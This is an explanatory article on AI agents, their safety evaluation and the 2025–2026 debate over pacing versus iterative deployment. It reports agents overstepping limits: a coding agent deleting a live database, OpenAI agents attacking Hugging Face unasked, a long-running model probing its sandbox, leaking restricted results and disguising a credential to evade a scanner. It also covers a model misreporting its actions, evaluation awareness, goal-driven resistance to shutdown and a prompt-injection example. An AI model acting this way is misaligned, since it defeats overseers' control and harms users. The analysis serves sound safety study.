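# The gap between how fast AI agents are deployed and how well their safety is understood

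## What AI agents are and what it means to understand their safety

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions with software tools, with limited human input. Unlike a chatbot that suggests a reply to an email, an agent can read the inbox, write the reply and send it. Well-known examples include ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Manus. Companies use agents for software engineering, research and customer service. Agents became mass products in 2025, and researchers and companies have since disagreed over whether developers released them faster than anyone could establish how, and how often, they fail.

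The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and note that even leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", which generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over a long period. These differences matter in practice because a program that looks up one fact on the web and a program that works unsupervised for a day may both be called agents, even though they need very different tests.

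### How an agent works

Every agent combines a model with other software. The model is the part that developers train, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or visit a website without the software around it, known as scaffolding or a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists what a harness contains: a loop, tools, guardrails, and a way of managing the context, which is the text the model receives at each step.

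The loop makes the system an agent, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it for the company's own coding product. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a programmer asking such an agent to fix a bug in the login section of a program. The harness adds the request to a set of standing instructions and passes the whole text to the model. The model produces a short plan and a tool call, which is a line of text that names a tool and says what to do with it, such as open a particular file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's context. Next, the model makes a tool call to run the program's existing tests, and the harness runs them and returns the list of failures. The model then writes a correction, the harness saves it, and the tests run again. If a test still fails, the model revises the correction. The cycle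 repeats until the model makes no further tool calls or the harness stops it, and the programmer may see only the finished work.

In a chat window, the same model might propose the same correction, but the programmer would read it before using it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. An agent's error takes effect as soon as the harness carries out the tool call, and the following steps may build on it. Anyone who reads the log afterwards is too late to stop it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

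The loop also gives outsiders a way to interfere. An agent's context mixes the user's request with text from web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The programmer's agent might open a file from a public code library and find a comment telling it to send the company's passwords to an outside address. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, explains that these attacks are especially hard to stop because they come through content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

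The safety of a model and the safety of an agent are therefore separate matters. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says an agent's behaviour depends on four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. It warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through weaknesses in the other layers. The same agent can also do more damage on a laptop inside a company network than on a private phone.

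One common precaution is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting the outside world. In a sandbox, the programmer's agent would work on a copy of the code, with no access to the live database. Developers use sandboxes to observe failures without serious harm, though this protection lasts only while the environment stays closed. A sandbox also makes an agent less useful, since the agent cannot do tasks such as sending email to people outside it.

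### Levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they involve their users. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and divides it into five levels according to the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer constant.

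| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They share out the tasks, and the user can take over any of them. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks for the user's opinion on sources and direction. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no means of taking it over. |
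| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential step. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch. |

Scales of this kind are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles and to the car industry's levels of driving automation.

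The levels describe how much autonomy the developer chooses to give an agent, not how capable the agent is. A very capable agent operates at a low level if it must consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision but can affect very little.

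Each step up the scale gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, which is the main consequence for safety. Approval at L4 protects the user only if the agent can tell which actions are consequential and the user reads each request before agreeing to it. Feng and colleagues worry about users who rubber-stamp requests. They suggest that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that using one in a sandbox could be justified.

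### From training to product

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns general patterns from that data. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct. In system integration, developers turn the model into an agent by attaching the harness and tools. The last two stages are deployment and the monitoring and updating that follow it.

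Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, often before any public release. External deployment makes the model or agent available to customers or the public. The companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. They sell finished agents and access to their models through an interface that other firms' software can call. A vendor may therefore build an agent on a model it did not train, with a harness and tools the laboratory has never seen, and a customer may then connect that agent to its own records.

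Each handover offers an opportunity for a check:

- During training, developers can test intermediate versions of the model and change course.
- Before internal deployment, they can test what the model might do with access to the company's own code and computers.
- Before external deployment, the laboratory can run safety evaluations, which are tests meant to show whether, how and how often a system behaves harmfully, and can invite outsiders to run their own.
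- A vendor can test the finished product, with its particular tools and permissions.
- After release, laboratories and vendors can monitor use, collect reports of incidents, and repair or withdraw the product.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told The Indian Express in August 2026 that outside evaluators currently check only the final version of a model, although much of the harm can occur earlier, in training and internal testing.

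Developers usually report their test results in a system card, a document that describes a model's or product's tests, risks and safeguards. A model's card does not necessarily cover the agents that vendors later build on that model.

### What it would mean to understand an agent's safety

Scientifically understanding an agent's safety would mean being able to predict which failures will occur, estimate how often they will occur, explain why they occur, and show that a safeguard works outside the test. A researcher may be able to do one of these without being able to do the others.

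Predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing how consistent it is as well as how often it succeeds. Two agents may each complete half of their tasks, but one always succeeds at the same half while the other has an even chance at every task. Only the first agent's users can learn which tasks to keep away from it. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by running each task several times, calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the result over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. They also ask whether performance survives small changes, such as a renamed data field or a tool that responds too slowly, and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They take these questions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which certification depends on consistent behaviour and on limits to the damage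 a failure can do.

The frequency of an agent's failures is hardest to estimate for the failures that matter most, because they are rare. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing something disastrous on each task. It has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a disaster, but would cause about a thousand disasters if customers gave it a million tasks. By comparison, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

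Severity complicates the estimate further. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the product from 1. A minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a grave breach in 1%, although few customers would consider them equally safe. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and they exclude the safety score from their overall average so that good ordinary performance cannot hide a rare catastrophe.

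An explanation matters because the same good behaviour can have different causes. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. The agent appeared to have learned to seek the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. More trials with the coin in its usual place, however many, would not have revealed the problem, but researchers who knew what the agent had learned could have predicted it. The cause of a failure also determines the remedy. Safety researchers distinguish capability failures, in which a system cannot do the task, from alignment failures, in which it pursues the task in ways that violate its intended limits. Improving the system's skills may fix a capability failure but make an alignment failure worse.

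Finally, a safeguard has to work in conditions that its designers did not choose. For example, some harmful requests that a model refuses in the present tense have succeeded when researchers rephrased them in the past tense. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds a difficulty that tests of bridges or aircraft do not have. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning text that OpenAI's o3 model generated during an evaluation, including the possibility that the task is a test. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a good result may be a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

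### Disclosure, accident records and the question in dispute

Published information is not a reliable sign of understanding, though people often treat it as one. One developer may know a good deal about an agent's failures and publish none of it, while another may publish a long system card whose tests predict very little. For their index, Staufer and colleagues recorded public information and ran no experiments on the agents. They enter "None found" where they found no public evidence of a practice, and "None" only where they confirmed its absence. Bengio and colleagues also treat gaps in science and undisclosed information as separate problems. Publishing more would let outsiders check what a company knows, but it would not fill the gaps in the science.

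A clean accident record is weak evidence too. An agent may have caused no known accident because it is safe, because few people have yet trusted it with anything important, or because nobody noticed or reported what went wrong. Wide use does not show that an agent is safe either, and the OECD cautions against confusing the adoption of agents with their maturity. An accident does not by itself prove that the developer failed to understand the risk. The developer could have predicted the failure, estimated its frequency correctly and judged the risk acceptable, as regulators do in other industries.

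No industry waits for complete understanding before it sells a product, so the dispute over agents is about how much understanding is enough. It involves three questions. The first is whether companies released agents before understanding their safety well enough, given how much autonomy the agents had and how much harm they could do. The second is why they did so, if they did. Companies may have hurried because of competition, research may have lacked money and people, or the science may be difficult. The third is whether to respond by slowing releases, changing how companies carry them out, or speeding up the research.

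## The view that agents were released too early and the pace should drop

Some AI researchers think companies released agents before anyone could show that they were safe. By September 2026, the heads of several of those companies were also calling for the industry to slow down. The argument is that agents do a great deal with little supervision, nobody can yet predict when they will fail, and some of the harm could be permanent, so developers should hold back until they have evidence of safety. People who accept this argument disagree about what holding back means. Some would never build the most autonomous agents, while others would keep building, but more slowly, with every company slowing down at once.

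### The case for waiting

One mistake by an unsupervised agent can lead to many more. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker who used a single agent to steal its user's confidential information could then damage the user's reputation or finances and choose other people to attack.

That example begins with one agent, but companies now run agents in large groups. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives this attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He accepts that it did little damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

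Better testing would help if tests could predict such behaviour, but some laboratory employees doubt that they can. Zvi Mowshowitz collects their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One employee, a Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes, writes that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Amodei concedes that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

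Companies usually release unpredictable software and fix it when it fails. This works only if the harm can be undone. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but Mitchell and colleagues list loss of life among the risks of agents, and many employees at AI labs fear losing control of the systems altogether.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues for this view by comparing AI to a bridge, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces. Soares writes that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if they disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. But closing a bridge delays commuters, while slowing AI could delay cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his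 father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

The focus of the argument also changed between 2025 and 2026. Mitchell and colleagues wrote about agents that companies were starting to sell, while Amodei and the laboratory employees write mostly about how fast companies train new models and use them to build the next ones. The Hugging Face attack helps to explain the change. Those agents did their damage during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule that only delayed sales to customers would not have prevented it. But someone can want slower training without believing that the agents already on sale came out too early.

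### Never building the most autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. One level up, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, and above that it chooses a tool and how to use it. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, though people still decide which tools exist. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it. Feng and colleagues instead rank agents by the user's role.

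An agent at the last step can write and run any program, so it is no longer limited to the tools it was given. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it could use this freedom to override human control.

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, then considered how each changes as the model gains control. Inaccuracy gets steadily worse. In a simple system it leads to the wrong tool, in a multi-step agent errors compound, and in a fully autonomous agent nothing limits what an error can lead to. For other values, more autonomy brings both benefits and harms. A more autonomous agent can give more help to a disabled user, for example, but agents that take over whole jobs put people out of work. They conclude that semi-autonomous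 agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

Mitchell and colleagues explain how harm could grow with autonomy, but they don't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their analysis is therefore better evidence that risk rises with autonomy than of how much it rises. It is also unclear which agents belong at the top level. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. A coding agent that writes a script and runs it in a sandbox fits the table's description but may not meet the definition, because the sandbox is a constraint. Anyone enforcing a ban would have to decide whether such agents count, since software engineering is one of the main uses of agents.

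In the same month, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, proposed an alternative to agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that a capable system with goals has reason to protect itself and resist being switched off, whatever those goals are, and that current training methods can produce goals nobody chose. They would therefore build a system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help with research. It could also guard against agents that other people build, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

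Someone could easily turn Scientist AI from a system that answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out each answer. Bengio's proposal therefore needs rules about how people use the system as well as a safe design. Companies would also have to give up a product that does a customer's work for one that only advises.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, set the limit at more advanced AI. Its October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support for building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. They could consistently accept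 every agent on sale in 2025, because none came close to superintelligence. Like Mitchell and Bengio, they believe some systems should not be built, at least for now, however careful the developer.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, AI could improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society may then need more time, but every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone together. The signatories ask the government to support an international effort to develop those means.

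The letter does not ask for a slowdown now, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out, and its signatories want different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll can imagine urgently needing a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposes stopping at all. The signatures are good evidence that people in the industry want to be able to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they want to do so.

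Most employees did not sign either. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Mowshowitz notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate.

Soares thinks the signatories understated the danger. Their phrase "emerging risks" could mean agents that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity, and a reader may think only of the first. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it because it let people with very different fears sign the same text.

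Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world may need to slow AI development "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further the same week, telling an interviewer that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September he responded to Amodei's essay with a short post, quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing little else of such importance in recent weeks, and promised, as Amodei had, to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He gave no argument of his own for slowing down.

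Amodei's essay has the fullest argument. He was persuaded by the Hugging Face attack and by recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he says had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 the models were capable enough to be worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in the Indian Express, he would use the time to run the laboratories more carefully, align models with human values, learn what happens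 inside them, and test them for longer.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, while outsiders check that they have done so. His argument depends on researchers having advanced agents to study, so it will not reassure someone who thinks those agents should never have been built.

### Where the two positions part

The main disagreement is about whether care can make a highly autonomous agent safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that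 AI could not be built safely.

Mitchell and colleagues would answer that careful development does not remove the source of the risk. The underlying models make errors and behave inconsistently, and each increase in autonomy leaves people less able to step in. On this view, a careful company can build a better agent, but building one that escapes human control is still a bad idea.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that careless developers make the risks much worse, and thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts safe AI is possible without explaining why he believes it or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong. This is a serious gap, because a promise to stop means little without some idea of what evidence would justify stopping.

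People who hold this view also disagree over whether a company should slow down alone. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and they don't make this conditional on what competitors do. The letter's signatories see competition as the main obstacle to slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes in his comment that no company or country will stop by itself, so everyone must coordinate to survive.

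In September, Amodei's position was closer to Gao's. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for rivals, but left limits on speed to agreements between companies and governments. Infobae contrasts him with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. The two men agreed almost entirely about the problem, but Anthropic carried on, and any slowdown depended on others.

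By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a short waiting period before using new models in AI research, though competitors had not promised to do the same. Amodei still opposes a full pause. He thinks it would be impractical, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and does not want to lose AI's benefits.

Amodei's reason for acting alone is that other companies may follow, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the industry, but Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds the industry up. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the added speed if the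 safety standards that others copy are inadequate.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics noticed that the companies calling for a slowdown had a great deal to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell its shares to the public. In a shorter note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts the comparison between outside evaluators at Anthropic and the supervisors who work inside banks, since bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to punish.

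Others fear that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules for frontier laboratories would favour firms that can afford large legal teams, and that those firms would end up writing the rules. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* traces this old worry about regulation to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Critics can point to Amodei's September essay, in which he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

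The delay that Anthropic announced in November drew a more specific complaint. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer who works with coding agents every day objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. It released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The programmer concedes that some of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock that day, and accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

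Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles. His main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. He wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has also written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The law he proposes would let American states set stricter rules and would leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he simply wants protection from rivals and lawsuits.

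A company can profit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed. The evidence about agents' failures does not depend on Amodei's motives, and people with no stake in Anthropic had made much of the same case before him. His motives matter more where the public has only the company's word, as with the reason for a delay or the date of a training run. Outside evaluators could help here, because Anthropic has promised to let them publish unfavourable findings. But Mowshowitz reports that by the end of November neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect their trade secrets.

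## The view that releasing agents in stages is how their safety is learned

OpenAI has long doubted that researchers can learn enough in the laboratory to justify holding agents back until someone shows they are safe. It favours iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and using what it learns from each stage to build safeguards for the next. Real users do things that no test designer would think of, so release reveals failures that laboratory tests miss. Early systems are also weak enough that people can survive their mistakes, and society copes better with many small changes than with one huge one. On this view, delay reduces safety because a company that waits learns more slowly.

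### From GPT-2 to agents

The idea grew out of OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because the company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry misplaced but says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, disputes this account. He argues that the GPT-2 release was already iterative because OpenAI released a smaller version first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

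OpenAI made this argument in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its name for AI systems generally smarter than humans. To avoid having only "one shot to get it right", the company proposed deploying weaker systems first and learning from them while the stakes were fairly low. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience. But it also promised to change course if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits. Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that "we can't just be reactive" about risks to humanity's existence, so from the start the argument applied only to systems whose mistakes people could survive. The company also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

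In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned, complaining that safety was taking a back seat. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a reply that Neowin reproduces that systems that act for their users would take an enormous amount of groundwork to make safe. They said that nobody could imagine every scenario in advance, so OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" as well as rigorous testing. They also said they were willing to accept later release dates.

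OpenAI explained the theory behind this in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive. If it arrives in a sudden leap, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. If it is one point in a series of gradually improving systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI had moved from the first view to the second, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

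OpenAI put this view into practice when it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) invited customers to have the agent plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. Altman advised against using it for anything high-stakes "until we have a chance to study and improve it in the wild". PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* remarks that OpenAI was apparently content to let its users discover how dangerous the product was. That is a fair description of iterative deployment. Customers take part in the experiment, and when it goes wrong, some of the harm falls on them and on people who never agreed to take part, such as anyone who receives an email the agent should not have sent.

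Companies also have a commercial reason to learn from customers, since it can help them attract more. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI needed feedback from real use to develop its technology further. He was explaining which products the company would build, not how it would make them safe. One release can help a company both improve its product and learn about its safety, but customers' complaints will mostly be about whether the agent did the job.

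### A long-running agent inside OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's most detailed example, a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI allowed limited use by its own staff and monitored it. The model soon misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published results it had been told to share only inside the company. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time could miss what the steps were leading to.

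OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work and alert the user. When engineers replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

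This is good evidence that real use can reveal failures that tests miss, although OpenAI checked its repairs itself and on a small set of cases. It is weaker evidence for releasing agents to the public, because the users were OpenAI's own employees, and the company could watch them closely and withdraw the model at once.

### Releasing safety policies early

Companies could develop their safety policies in stages too. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that they should publish rough policies early and revise them often, because mature risk management could take decades. Nuclear regulators concentrate on accidents that damage the reactor core, and drug regulators look at effects that researchers define in advance. The possible harms of AI are broader and vaguer, and many would come from systems that do not exist yet. To judge whether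 AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a company would want to know which steps it makes easier, for whom, and by how much. It may not get good answers until a system can give such help, and by then the danger may be serious.

Karnofsky has in mind if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Such a commitment can be useful even if nobody can enforce it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a look back by someone who helped devise these policies, explains that a company would work hard to get the protections ready because falling short would be embarrassing.

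Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies of this kind by 2024, and all called them preliminary. Karnofsky would prefer critics to ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions they leave open, rather than complain about a lack of rigour. He admits that companies had made few public revisions when he wrote. Counting revisions can also mislead, because a company can revise a policy to loosen it. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic changed its policy in many places to gain flexibility, which could mean correcting unworkable rules or weakening inconvenient ones.

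Governments cannot revise their rules so easily, because every change to a law starts a new political fight. Karnofsky suggests laws that, for example, require outside audits but leave the details to companies. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, through whom he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His case does not depend on releasing agents early. A company can replace a poor safety policy before it does much damage, but a poor agent may have deleted a customer's files by the time the company replaces it. Someone who wants to hold agents back could still want companies to publish rough policies now.

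### What the argument needs

Releasing agents in stages makes them safer only under four conditions:

- Someone notices the failures.
- People can reverse the damage, or it is small enough to bear.
- The lessons reach developers in time for the next release.
- The next system resembles the last one closely enough for the lessons to apply.

Small trials can easily miss rare failures, and larger ones reveal them only by letting them happen. A trial of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly expose a disaster that occurs once in every 1,000, but about ten disasters would occur along the way. Users may also stop looking for failures. In January 2026 Altman told developers that he had resolved not to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours because it seemed to behave reasonably. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own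 AI security rule*, he worried that people would come to trust agents because failures are so rare, even though some may be catastrophic. He also thought alignment problems could go unnoticed for weeks or months.

Some damage is permanent even when the developer reacts quickly. OpenAI promptly withdrew the results that its long-running model had published, but other programmers had already seen them, and six later record-breaking entries in the same contest cited them. No harm came of it, but if the model had published a customer's medical records, the company couldn't have taken those back either.

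It also takes time to turn lessons into safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, concludes that the release cycle had become too fast. Internal tests caught these faults before the model reached customers, so the case also shows that companies can learn a good deal without releasing a model.

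Even a single company may not apply a lesson widely enough. OpenAI had seen its long-running model break out of a sandbox before the Hugging Face attack. Yet *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the attack showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that the company significantly restructured its research systems afterwards.

The long-running model also shows how experience with one system can mislead developers about the next. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandboxes, while this one often kept looking for a way out. Anyone who had watched only the earlier models would have expected it to give up too. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". This weakens its case for gradual learning, because even if a model's abilities improve steadily, a dangerous behaviour can appear suddenly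 once the model is persistent enough to keep trying.

### Whether holding back causes a bigger jump

Withholding systems might make the eventual change more abrupt. If developers keep training new models in private, outsiders gain no experience with them. When one of them releases a model, everyone has to adjust to several steps of progress at once. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one.

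But unreleased progress builds up into a jump only if training continues while release stops, not if developers slow both. The argument is a reason not to stockpile powerful models, but it doesn't count against the slower training that Amodei wants. A supporter of early release could answer that rivals will keep training anyway. That is a real difficulty, but it is a better reason for companies to slow down together than for any of them to release an agent it does not understand.

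Release can also bring the next system sooner, because it earns money for training and puts pressure on competitors. In 2023 OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. When new versions arrive a month apart, skipping one leaves the public only slightly behind. Mowshowitz thought people could skip GPT-6.1 Astra without losing much and learn from its failure.

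### How OpenAI has qualified the view

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment but now asks for more evidence before each step. In April 2026 Altman wrote that society must adjust to each new level of AI capability in turn, which takes time. He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy. He expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

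In September, after Amodei's essay, Altman criticised laboratories' earlier safety frameworks, including OpenAI's. He wrote that they had served their purpose but dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models rather than their development, Free Press Journal reports. Iterative deployment has the same weakness if learning begins only at release, which would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had begun to prepare safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before some training runs.

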